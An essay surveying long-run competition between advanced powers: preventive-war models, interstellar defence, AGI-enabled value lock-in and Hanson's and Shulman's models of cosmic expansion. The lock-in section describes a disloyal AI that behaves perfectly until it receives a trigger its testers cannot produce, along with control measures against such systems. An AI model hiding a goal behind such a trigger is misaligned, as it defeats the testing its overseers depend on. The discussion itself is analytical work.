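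Stone thinks somebody might hide a swarm for a short time, but he gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working. The collectors would be very thin and hard to see from Earth, and a company could say they were there to power an asteroid mine. He also doubts that several powers could share the Sun stably. Anyone could put collectors closer in and shade everybody else's, so the rivals might keep moving inward until their equipment could no longer withstand the heat.

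A commenter replied to Stone that no such gap would open. Machines that can copy themselves in space can presumably do so on Earth, and everyone who had them would start multiplying them immediately. Because a year's delay would be decisive, no faction would accept one. The commenter compared accepting such a delay to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone answered that a weaker country might still overtake the others if it put everything into space while they fought for survival on Earth, or if it already owned mines and factories in space.

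The commenter's reply seems right about rivals who have the same technology and know it. Such rivals would all hurry, which makes a decisive head start less likely but is also the pressure Karnofsky fears. The reply doesn't cover rivals who first get the technology at different times, and by the arithmetic above a gap of even a few months could matter. Davidson suspects that growth on Earth would settle the contest before anyone needed to go to space.

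All of this may also be much further off than these writers suppose. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the common claim that Dyson swarms would follow within a few years of automated AI research, and calls for more thought about what building one would take. Another of Stone's commenters compared the gap between today's space industry and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. If factories in space multiply slowly, a small lead stays small and a late starter has time to respond.

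### Why a rival might attack early

A country that sees a rival pulling ahead has to decide whether to attack now or wait. War is puzzling if both sides are rational, because it destroys things they could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to find one because each hides its strength and has a reason to bluff. Or they may find one but be unable to trust each other to keep it. This inability to make binding promises is the commitment problem, and Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

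Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, of which 0.1 comes now and 0.9 later. A has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance later, because B is growing faster. The winner takes everything still to come, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of whatever is at stake when the war starts.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, B might give it all of the present 0.1 to keep the peace. B can also promise to be generous later, but A should believe only a promise that B will still want to keep. In the later period, B could fight over the remaining 0.9 and expect 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.72, so it would never settle for less. That leaves A at most 0.18 later, for a total of at most 0.28. Because this is less than 0.4, A attacks, even though both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

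Both lose by this. An enforceable agreement that gave A 0.45 and B 0.55 would leave each better off than war, from which each expects 0.4. But A can foresee that, without enforcement, B would break the agreement as soon as it was strong enough, because B could then expect 0.72 from fighting, while its 55 per cent of the later stakes would be worth about 0.5.

The result changes if war is more destructive. The 0.28 is the best case for A, because it assumes A gets everything that B would rather give up than fight over. If B drove the hardest possible bargain later, A would have only the 0.1 it received at the start.

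| Cost of war to each side | A attacks now | A's best peace | A's worst peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Peace becomes possible when war costs each side about 0.16, and once the cost passes 0.4 A prefers even the worst peace to attacking.

The timing of the stakes matters just as much. If half of the value came now and half later, and war costs were again 0.1, A could get up to 0.6 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. The example leads to war because nearly all the value lies in the future. People who believed the winner would own the galaxy for billions of years would see their situation the same way.

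Powell's general rule in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is that fighting breaks out when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides would save by not fighting. For very patient states that bargain repeatedly, his condition for preventive war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in one side's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of victory cannot change by more than 100 percentage points.

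Preventive war also requires power to shift quickly. When it shifts slowly, the rising country can make a series of concessions as it grows, each enough to prevent an attack for the time being. There is usually time for this when economies double every 30 years, but there would not be if they doubled every month. Accelerating growth therefore makes preventive war more likely, as well as making leads larger.

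A country might also attack because whoever strikes first has an advantage, as in Bostrom's altered Cold War. Powell shows that this works much like a shift in power, because a country that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own prospects suddenly worsen. For patient states the threshold is the same as before. If war destroys 20 per cent of the stakes, a country's chance of winning has to be more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its rival does.

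Concessions can cause the same trouble when the disputed thing is a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. If each small concession of territory shifts the military balance only slightly, the weaker side can keep giving ground and war need not follow. But war can follow if control of one ridge or river suddenly changes who would win. By this reasoning, sunlight might be fairly safe to divide, since each side could take a little more or less of it, but Mercury might not be if whoever held it could build collectors far faster than anyone else.

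Better information about a rival can make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain kept making concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, then went to war once it was confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. Similarly, inspectors who proved that a rival was about to pull far ahead might provoke the attack they hoped to prevent.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that both of the causes of war he identifies, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk in that period. A country might be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI project for the same reasons. Once several powers have advanced technology, the problem could recur each time one of them gains a lead.

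However, the temptation to attack is strongest while the rivals are still close. A country that discovers its weakness too late has little to gain by attacking. In the example, if A's chance of winning had fallen to a tenth, the expected value to A of a war over everything would be 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A leader that grew quickly and secretly enough might therefore avoid being attacked, which gives it another reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

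### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, is one historical test of whether a country will attack a rival while it is ahead. A few public figures, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. American leaders knew it would end, but they did not start a war.

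This is consistent with the theory. America had only around ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. A war would have been long and expensive, and America could not be sure of winning. The expected shift was also smaller than the one in the example. America would lose its monopoly but could still defend itself, and once both sides had large arsenals, each would lose far more in a war than it could gain. By Powell's rule, losses that large rule out a preventive war.

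But nobody knows what odds American leaders had in mind, and it is easy to choose numbers afterwards that fit what happened. The example also leaves out other reasons they had to hold back, including that many Americans would have been appalled by an unprovoked attack on a recent ally and that officials expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did. The case does show that a country with a temporary advantage will not always use it. It is weaker evidence that rivals with advanced AI would be as restrained, because they might expect permanent defeat, whereas Truman's advisers expected a dangerous stalemate.

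Smaller preventive attacks have also happened. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 because it feared an Iraqi bomb, and no general war followed. Advanced technology might make such limited strikes less destructive, for example by letting one side disable the other's data centres without killing anybody. Such strikes would more easily meet Powell's condition, provided that the victim could not retaliate more destructively.

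### Attack and defence between the stars

Stone makes a more hopeful argument about the distant future. He thinks settled star systems would be defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. He estimates that a defender using a fifth of a Dyson swarm's output could stop an attacker using all of a similar swarm's output, and he finds it plausible that a twentieth would be enough. These numbers are guesses, though the reasons for them are fairly clear.

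Distance is the defender's main advantage. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was 100 years ago, and its weapons take at least another century to arrive, so it has to plan for defences that may have improved for 200 years. It won't learn whether the attack succeeded until a century after the weapons arrive. The defender can react at once, using the energy and materials of its own star. It could surround itself with clouds of debris to absorb the first shots, which would give it time to move its energy collectors out of the way.

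Repairs would probably also take fewer resources than interstellar weapons. Even after destroying everything in the system, the attacker would have to occupy it, and surviving ships might return and rebuild from the wreckage. Stone grants that radiation might easily kill the people who live there, but the attacker would gain nothing by killing them if AI systems ran the collectors and the defences.

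In Powell's terms, even a large shift in power between settled stars might not be worth fighting over, because attacks would take a lot of resources and probably fail. Permanent defence could still be a burden. Stone thinks that each system would have to maintain its debris and keep watch forever, because an undefended one could be destroyed without warning. Powell shows that states sometimes fight to escape such a burden, when deterring an enemy indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. But if Stone's ratio is even roughly right, eliminating an enemy at another star would take far more resources than deterring it.

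None of this protection exists early on. When the first ships reach a star, Stone expects fights between them to favour the attacker until a basic swarm is built, which might take 20 years. Before interstellar travel, all of the rivals are in one solar system, where light travels from the Sun to the Earth in eight minutes, so nobody has to rely on century-old information. At this stage, Stone thinks a power with five times as much energy as its rival could destroy that rival, perhaps with lasers or missiles.

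Strong defences later on could also make the early competition worse. If nobody can take a star system from whoever settles it first, arriving first is worth far more, and so is stopping a rival before it leaves. Although two powers that both expected settlements to be safe from attack would have good reason to leave each other's alone, they would have just as much reason to fight over who got to build them.

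## Whether one victor could rule for good

When a contest between technologically mature powers ends in outright victory, the winner has no human rival left to fear and might rule for good. Dictators have wanted this before and none has come close, so the argument has to explain what would be different. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Past regimes fell or changed because rulers died, generations replaced each other, governments controlled their societies imperfectly, nature upset their plans, people wanted improvements, or foreigners attacked.
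2. Advanced technology could remove all of these causes except foreign attack, and a victor has already dealt with that.
3. The victor could build institutions that preserve its goals for millions or billions of years.
4. Some victor would choose to.

### Why no regime has lasted

A lot changes when a ruler dies and power passes to children or allies, and over a long period this happens many times. Karnofsky points out that digital rulers need not die, and he expects that science could probably stop ageing in biological ones too. It is unclear how much difference this would make. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg, who calculated that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power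 only four years longer. These claims seem to conflict, but they could both be right if most dictators lose power while still alive and regimes change course after the few who die in office. In that case, immortality would mainly help rulers who had already brought other threats to their power under control.

Karnofsky thinks the turnover of generations has also driven much of the change in history. A region of digital people could quickly reach the largest population it can support, after which nobody would have to die and nobody new would have to arrive. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects most new beings to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, so a dictator could fill a country with subjects who sincerely approve of him, and he would not need to spy on them.

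MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might be less stable than it sounds. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would also want to be in charge. A regime would probably do better with newly designed AI than with faithful copies of its ruler.

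Karnofsky uses the word "chaos" for everything that a government fails to notice or prevent. Technology has already extended governments' reach, and their control over digital people could be almost complete. Present-day dictatorships give some reason to doubt this. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials falsify statistics that affect their careers, and that machine learning cannot repair false data. Mistakes may also last longer where few people can openly criticise them. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, mentions the hope that chatbots might undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. These points apply best to regimes that depend on human officials. AI systems with no careers to protect would have less reason to falsify data, though a dictator who punished criticism could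 still have a badly mistaken picture of his country.

Natural shocks seem easier to deal with. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the Sun for years. Digital people need little except electricity and hardware, so a civilisation of them running on nuclear power could survive that.

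The wish to improve things is different because technology does not remove it. Karnofsky suggests that a very advanced society might be more willing to keep what it has because it would have less left to improve. That is plausible for health and wealth, but people who disagree about religion or justice would still want change, however rich they were, unless the regime had chosen their opinions.

Finnveden and colleagues also list new technology among the things that have upset many societies. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. New technology stops causing such upheavals once nothing important is left to invent. But a victor that was "technologically mature" only in Karnofsky's loose sense would have to survive or forbid many more inventions.

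### How a regime could keep its goals

*AGI and Lock-in* is the most detailed attempt to show that an institution could last this long. Jess Riedel, one of its three authors, also wrote the informal notes that Karnofsky relies on for his claims about stability, so the paper is not independent support for Karnofsky. MacAskill's argument about institutions summarises the one in the paper. The paper is mainly about what AGI would make possible, with much less on what is likely.

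Finnveden and colleagues first argue that a regime with AGI could store its goals as a whole mind, either a copy of a person's or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. Whenever a hard question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it. Writing, by comparison, preserves only a little of what its author thought, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they had never heard of.

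Digital error correction would keep the stored mind intact. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies of the data and uses the version most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 1 time in 3,400, and a majority of five about 1 time in 100,000. The same method works for computation. The extra hardware grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps doubles the extra hardware. The method fails if one accident hits every copy, so the regime would spread its copies over the Earth and later through space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

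However, error correction does nothing about a mind that changes because it has learned something. An AI that runs a country has to learn a great deal. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, a new fact or argument might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their case and suggest several precautions:

- Reset systems often to a state that the regime has tested thoroughly.
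- Have copies that have learned little supervise copies that have learned a lot.
- For important decisions, brief many copies of the original mind in different ways, let them argue, and take a vote.
- Test systems in simulated emergencies, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

A known gap in testing is that a disloyal system could behave perfectly until it receives a signal its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising any system that receives such a signal and trying to read its intentions directly, though they are unsure how readable future systems will be. As a last resort, the regime could ban any philosophy that unsettled its systems, or halt technological progress. If it halted progress too early, it might never leave the Earth, where complex life is expected to die out in one or two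 billion years as the Sun changes.

All of these precautions assume that people can set an AI's goals. Permanent rule requires obedient AI forever, while adversarial technological maturity requires it only during the contest. The victor would at least have an easier job than earlier developers. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow, expensive safety methods because it could stop anyone else from building better systems.

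The last part of the paper supposes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI does all the work it depends on, so a strike or mutiny cannot bring it down. It could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later it would be between $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that this much surveillance would be needed. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

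They think few things could end such a regime. It might meet equally powerful aliens, but probably not for billions of years. Usable energy will eventually run out. They are also unsure about hacking, which might do worldwide damage in a world with a single centre of power. They are most confident that a regime could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

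The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a future of digital people, is much more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that firms, cities and nations outlive their members and still change their values, and that software never dies but "consistently rots". In *Will World Government Rot?* he warns that global governance might make the whole world system more prone to decay. An institution that could restart its founders and have them check its work might keep its values longer than a firm does, but nobody has run one for even a year. The argument for its stability offers a remedy for each known cause of failure, so it leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of. Finnveden and colleagues concede this about drifting values.

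### Rivals and the cost of control

Hanson made his main objection earlier, in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021), replying to Karnofsky's picture of virtual worlds that reset themselves whenever a ruler is in danger. Hanson expects digital people to do nearly all of the world's work, including looking after the computers they run on. A ruler who kept them busy in a fantasy world would be supporting an enormous population that produced nothing. If he used them as workers and then reset them, they would wake up knowing how to do jobs that no longer existed. Spying and censorship would use up more resources. Hanson thinks many totalitarian states have already lost to outside competitors because of burdens like these.

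Even a small handicap compounds while economies are growing. Suppose a free society and a rigid one start at the same size, and the rigid one doubles nine times for every ten doublings of the free one. After the free society has doubled ten times, it is twice as large as the rigid one. After 55 doublings, the number needed to build a Dyson swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, it is about 45 times as large. The handicap matters much less once both have stopped growing, if neither can take the other's territory.

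Karnofsky replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that a society can lock in some things without becoming much less competitive. Modern states have differed greatly in ideology and in respect for human rights while still competing with each other, and technology might make it easier to enforce an ideology or a status hierarchy without falling behind. Hanson's post had already made exceptions for a world government and for a place where defence takes far fewer resources than attack. He answered that if lock-in depends on one of these, digital life has little to do with it, and Karnofsky should show that one of them is likely. Karnofsky said digital life still gives rulers more tools for making temporary power last, such as the ability to reset people's minds but keep the results of their research.

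Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons to expect that a regime will have to sacrifice less to keep control. If AI systems work equally well whatever goal they serve, a regime loses little by insisting on loyal ones. A society made very rich by AI could also pay for stability without leaving anyone in need. Neither reason would satisfy Hanson while rivals were still growing fast, because even a very rich society could lose to a rival that had become richer.

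In his essay on lock-in, Karnofsky describes three ways military competition might end. The first power to automate research might take over the Earth, and there is no sign of anyone beyond it who could challenge that power. The major powers might see this coming and divide the galaxy, perhaps with an enforceable promise never to encroach on each other. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack, as Stone expects. A mixture is also possible, in which powers could attack but the risk is so great that nobody wants to start a war. Karnofsky gives no odds for these outcomes, so he does not fully answer Hanson's demand. MacAskill goes further and expects one country or group of allies to become far more powerful than all the others. Whether he is right depends on how quickly followers could copy a leader, which is disputed.

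Hanson's objection has little force against a single victor, because a government with no outside competitors can waste resources without being overtaken. He says he does worry about that case. His argument applies to a dictator who controls only one region while freer rivals grow nearby.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects to how the single ruler is supposed to come to power. The version of *AGI and Lock-in* he was responding to begins with most of the world's major powers agreeing to set up the ruling institution, and he finds it utopian to expect that much peace. But the paper's later steps require only that the institution be dominant, regardless of how it became so, and a victor in adversarial technological maturity could achieve dominance by conquest.

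### One region or everything

Permanent rule over a region falls far short of permanent rule over everyone. *What Is Lock-In* reports that Riedel calls lock-in global only if it applies to all life that originates on Earth. A galaxy divided among a thousand unchanging regimes would not meet that definition, and some of those regimes might be good places to live. A regional tyrant also needs neighbours who cannot or will not attack, while a global one has to stop anyone from getting away until its own ships have claimed everything within reach, since an escaped colony could grow into a rival.

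Even a ruler of the whole world could not govern the galaxy from one capital, because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross it. Finnveden and colleagues think the regime could still hold together if every expedition left with the same goals and an agreed procedure for settling differences. The expeditions would then follow their original instructions, and a ruler who changed his mind could not tell the distant ones in time.

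MacAskill thinks that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime does. His example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but who won could still affect how good the future was. He calls this persistent path-dependence. An event has it if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a good part of civilisation's existence, and those effects predictably make the future better or worse.

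He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Roughly, someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100 would be noticeably less uncertain about how the rest of the future would turn out. He bases the figure on his own judgement rather than a model.

### Why a closed society might stay closed

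A victor that could keep its society unchanged forever might not want to. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution with a goal they could not later change. But MacAskill expects that people in power will usually try to keep it, at least for a little longer. Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 people to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and later rulers have repeatedly purged their opponents. Self-interest would be enough reason to seek permanent power if a ruler expected to live indefinitely, as would fear that fascists might take over next.

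Karnofsky argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that refuses to lock anything in can always change its mind, whereas a few years under a government that favours lock-in could settle things indefinitely. If an open society has a 1 per cent chance of closing in each century, its chance of still being open is 37 per cent after 10,000 years and about 0.004 per cent after 100,000. Digital people who think much faster than humans might fit a great deal of history into a short time.

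The conclusion follows only if closed societies almost never reopen and the danger of closing does not shrink too quickly. If open societies had a 1 per cent chance of closing each century and closed societies had the same chance of reopening, societies would be open half of the time in the long run. If the chance of reopening were 0.01 per cent, they would be closed 99 per cent of the time. And if an open society halved the danger of closing every century, starting from 1 per cent, the total chance that it ever closed would be only about 2 per cent.

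MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" can be checked in a similar way. He imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving the 27 periods needed to last a billion years. If that chance of losing power halves each time, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. So it has to become much more secure with each period, as well as plan further ahead. The precautions in *AGI and Lock-in* might achieve that, but an open society's precautions against tyranny could also make that society more secure with each period.

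An open society that made closing impossible would have locked in its own openness, and perhaps little else. Hanson's 2022 post quotes MacAskill on this "lock-in paradox", in which people must make some institutions permanent to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. Karnofsky's argument from time therefore makes it likely that something eventually gets locked in, but not necessarily a tyranny.

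MacAskill describes an AGI that understands a constitution, has the goal of enforcing it, and commands or constrains every police and military robot. That constitution could name a ruler, but it could instead protect free speech and regular elections. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good to make an institution immune to all changes except those that people endorse, such as changes that come from voting or moral reflection. They also think AI could enforce a compromise between groups with different values, so such a constitution need not come from a single victor.

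Schliesser is wary of the whole project. He says most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values result from conquest, and he notes that the Hundred Schools of Thought, the period MacAskill admires for its variety of ideas, is also known as the Warring States period. Schliesser thinks pluralism is possible without permanent war, but he would look for institutions that prevent empire and keep many cultures alive. Hanson fears that a central power strong enough to hold back harmful competition would itself cause the lock-in MacAskill wants to avoid. An enforcement system that answered to the constitution rather than to any person or group would reduce that danger, but a victor would have to give up control of its own army to create one.

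## What competition without end would select for

A contest between technologically mature powers might never have a winner. The rivals could keep expanding as long as there was anything left to take, and whichever kind of rival expanded fastest would end up with most of the galaxy. Karnofsky calls this "predictable competitive dynamics". The other long-run futures he lists are lock-in chosen by governments and "true dynamism", in which events stay open and unpredictable.

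Karnofsky reasons that digital beings might control everything about their surroundings except the military threat from other societies. The most ambitious, productive and aggressive of them would then tend to crowd out the rest, until most of the galaxy belonged to beings who did little but strive for resources. Nobody would have to want this outcome or enforce it. He thinks Hanson's objection to lock-in implies it, because if tyranny makes a society less competitive, so does leisure.

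### What people might give up to compete

Bostrom described two versions of this future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In the first, people have become software and can replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same job better. Those who replace more of their minds earn more and make more copies of themselves. The most efficient arrangement might eventually contain nothing conscious, and the economy would keep producing and inventing with nobody to benefit.

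In the second version, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humans spend a lot of effort on music, jokes, games and love. Bostrom suggests that such habits spread partly because they are hard to fake, and so showed a person's qualities to mates and allies. Digital minds might prove their abilities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect them. He contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, who would keep up these activities for their own sake, with agents who care only about multiplying. Once the activities stop helping agents compete, those who care only about multiplying outnumber the rest.

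Bostrom presents both versions as possibilities. If evolution tends this way, he thinks the only remedy may be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could tax the pure multipliers and support everyone else. Hanson also thinks the outcome depends on coordination. Hanson (2003) wrote in a message to the Extropians mailing list that without unified control over the universe, nobody can take over evolution in the long run. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

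### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what uncoordinated expansion would favour. In his model, space is nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. The number of surviving seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to its next destination is

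G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has gathered for launching, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. R grows the longer the colony waits, and A grows with distance.

Suppose each colony at the front delivered two surviving seeds. A colony could then launch slightly earlier, with fewer resources, and still deliver more than one. Colonies that did so would pull ahead while still growing in number, and would become the new front. This process stops only when G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, has fallen to 1. A frontier colony that launches a million seeds would therefore lose all but one of them on average, and the front advances at the highest speed at which colonies can still replace themselves.

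In the model, this happens even if no colonist wants it at first, provided that colonists' values vary or mutate, colonies can act on those values, and the expansion lasts long enough. Colonists who prefer to linger drop out of the front, and most colonists behind the front descend from ones who were once part of it.

Most of the settled universe eventually lies far behind the front, so what people do there matters more. Hanson finds that colonists there who keep their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations. They would leave behind resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass, much as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the trunks. A slower wave of colonists with other preferences could later use these resources. Hanson says that not studying such waves is perhaps the most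 serious gap in his analysis.

In the model, colonists sometimes do better by leaving an oasis later. If seeds have the same chance of dying in every light year they travel, the best time to leave is when growth at the oasis starts to slow. Rivals who wanted their descendants to keep up with the front might therefore stay in the solar system while their economies were still accelerating.

Hanson wrote the paper to help explain why we see no aliens, and he does not say in it whether the wildfire would be bad. His own opinion of competitive futures is more favourable than the title suggests. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016) and on his blog, he has argued that people who work nearly all the time for little more than subsistence can still have lives worth living. If he is right, an enormous number of such lives might add up to a great deal of good. Selection for hard work also need not produce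 misery, since people who enjoy a job may do it better than people who hate it. But this defence applies only to conscious workers, so it does not cover Bostrom's first version.

### How little good values might cost

Carl Shulman thinks that people with good values could keep up with rivals who care only about expansion. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), he imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

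The Locusts and the Eudaimonians would both send self-copying probes. Each probe would need an AI to run it, astronomical records to steer by and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guesses that an instruction to create good lives at the end would add about a billionth to this data. Because the engines, shielding and factories weigh far more than the data storage, he guesses that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at nearly the speed of light.

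Random delays along the way would matter far more than those four days. If each side's arrival times varied by about a year, those four days would lower the Eudaimonians' chance of reaching a given star first from 50 per cent to about 49.7 per cent.

Shulman acknowledges that any handicap would be fatal in a universe without limits. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, which gives each a head start towards the stars on its own side. With a handicap of a trillionth, the Eudaimonians would lose that head start after 10 trillion light years. The Locusts could then get around them and take nearly everything beyond. But cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and only those within some billions of light years are reachable, so the race would be over long before the handicap mattered.

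The loss from putting resources into good living instead of growth compounds, just as the loss from tyranny does. If the Eudaimonians and the Locusts start at the same size and the Eudaimonians give up a share *s* of their growth rate, they are 2^(−*s*N) times the Locusts' size after the Locusts have doubled N times.

| Share of growth diverted | 10 doublings | 46 doublings | 100 doublings | 1,000 doublings |
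| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One billionth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 93% | 73% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 4% | 0.1% | almost nothing |

Forty-six doublings would take a civilisation from the world's present electricity supply to roughly the Sun's whole output. Over that range the Eudaimonians could easily sustain a diversion of 1 per cent, but not one of 10 per cent. If growth never ended, even the smallest diversion would eventually reduce them to a vanishing fraction of the Locusts' size.

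Starting shares matter too. If the Eudaimonians begin with 99 per cent of everything and divert a tenth of their growth, they still hold about 80 per cent after 46 doublings, but only about 9 per cent after 100.

Once rivals expand beyond the solar system, the formula probably overstates how much a civilisation falls behind by spending on good living. Travel time then limits growth, and if a civilisation spends a tenth of its income on pleasure, its ships need not fly a tenth slower.

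Hanson and Shulman could therefore agree about the mathematics and still expect different futures, because they assume different numbers of rounds of selection. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has very few generations, because the probes fly directly from one solar system to each galaxy. According to the forum post *Relativistic Colonization*, each probe then copies itself and sends a copy to every star in that galaxy.

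The competition may not be limited to a few rounds, however. *Space races* notes that the long-range plan was not designed for speed, and that competitors might choose differently. If a chain of short hops turned out to be faster, the Locusts would use it and the others would have to do the same.

Shulman mainly proposes that the Eudaimonians divert almost nothing while they expand at nearly full speed, and turn their resources to good lives only after they reach the most distant galaxies. Hanson largely agreed in a comment on the post. He said that people who controlled a large part of the original frontier could end up with a large part of whatever was left unburned, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding it in a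 human.

This strategy secures the Eudaimonians a share of the galaxies, but they would still waste resources on speed whenever the Locusts did, as long as it brought them more in the end. Accelerating a probe to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy as accelerating it to 99 per cent. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the faster probe would arrive about 90 million years earlier after a journey of 10 billion light years. Rivals who kept whatever they reached first might willingly spend the extra energy.

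Shulman expects the waste to decline as the universe fills up. Burning a star for speed is useful only while unclaimed territory remains ahead, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes the size of the loss as unclear, because nobody knows whether a civilization could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to launch more or faster probes. Even without waste, Shulman says, an even split with the Locusts might be only half as good as having the whole universe.

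### Whether patient people can copy the winners

Shulman's proposal is a case of a more general idea. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano supposes that misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest, and asks whether humans can expect to decide how at least 99 per cent of the universe is used. Jessica Taylor had argued that they can. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

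The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory, where "strategy stealing" is a way to prove that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. The assumption would mean that good values do not put the Eudaimonians at a disadvantage against the Locusts. The Eudaimonians could do whatever the Locusts do to gain influence, then use that influence for something better.

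People who copy the winners can expect only to keep the share of resources they started with, so those with good values who begin with 1 per cent would finish with about 1 per cent. Christiano's example is encouraging because it assumes that humans start with nearly all the resources.

The assumption also fails when people value things they cannot postpone. Someone who wants to preserve the Earth's forests, or to spend the next fifty years with living friends, cannot put this off for billions of years while probes claim the galaxies. People with such values would use resources early and fall behind rivals who did not mind waiting.

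Fragility causes a similar problem. A Locust civilisation made entirely of machines might use weapons that poison a planet. Biological humans could build the same weapons, but they would suffer far more if both sides used them. They might have to spend a lot on shelter or become digital before they could compete on equal terms.

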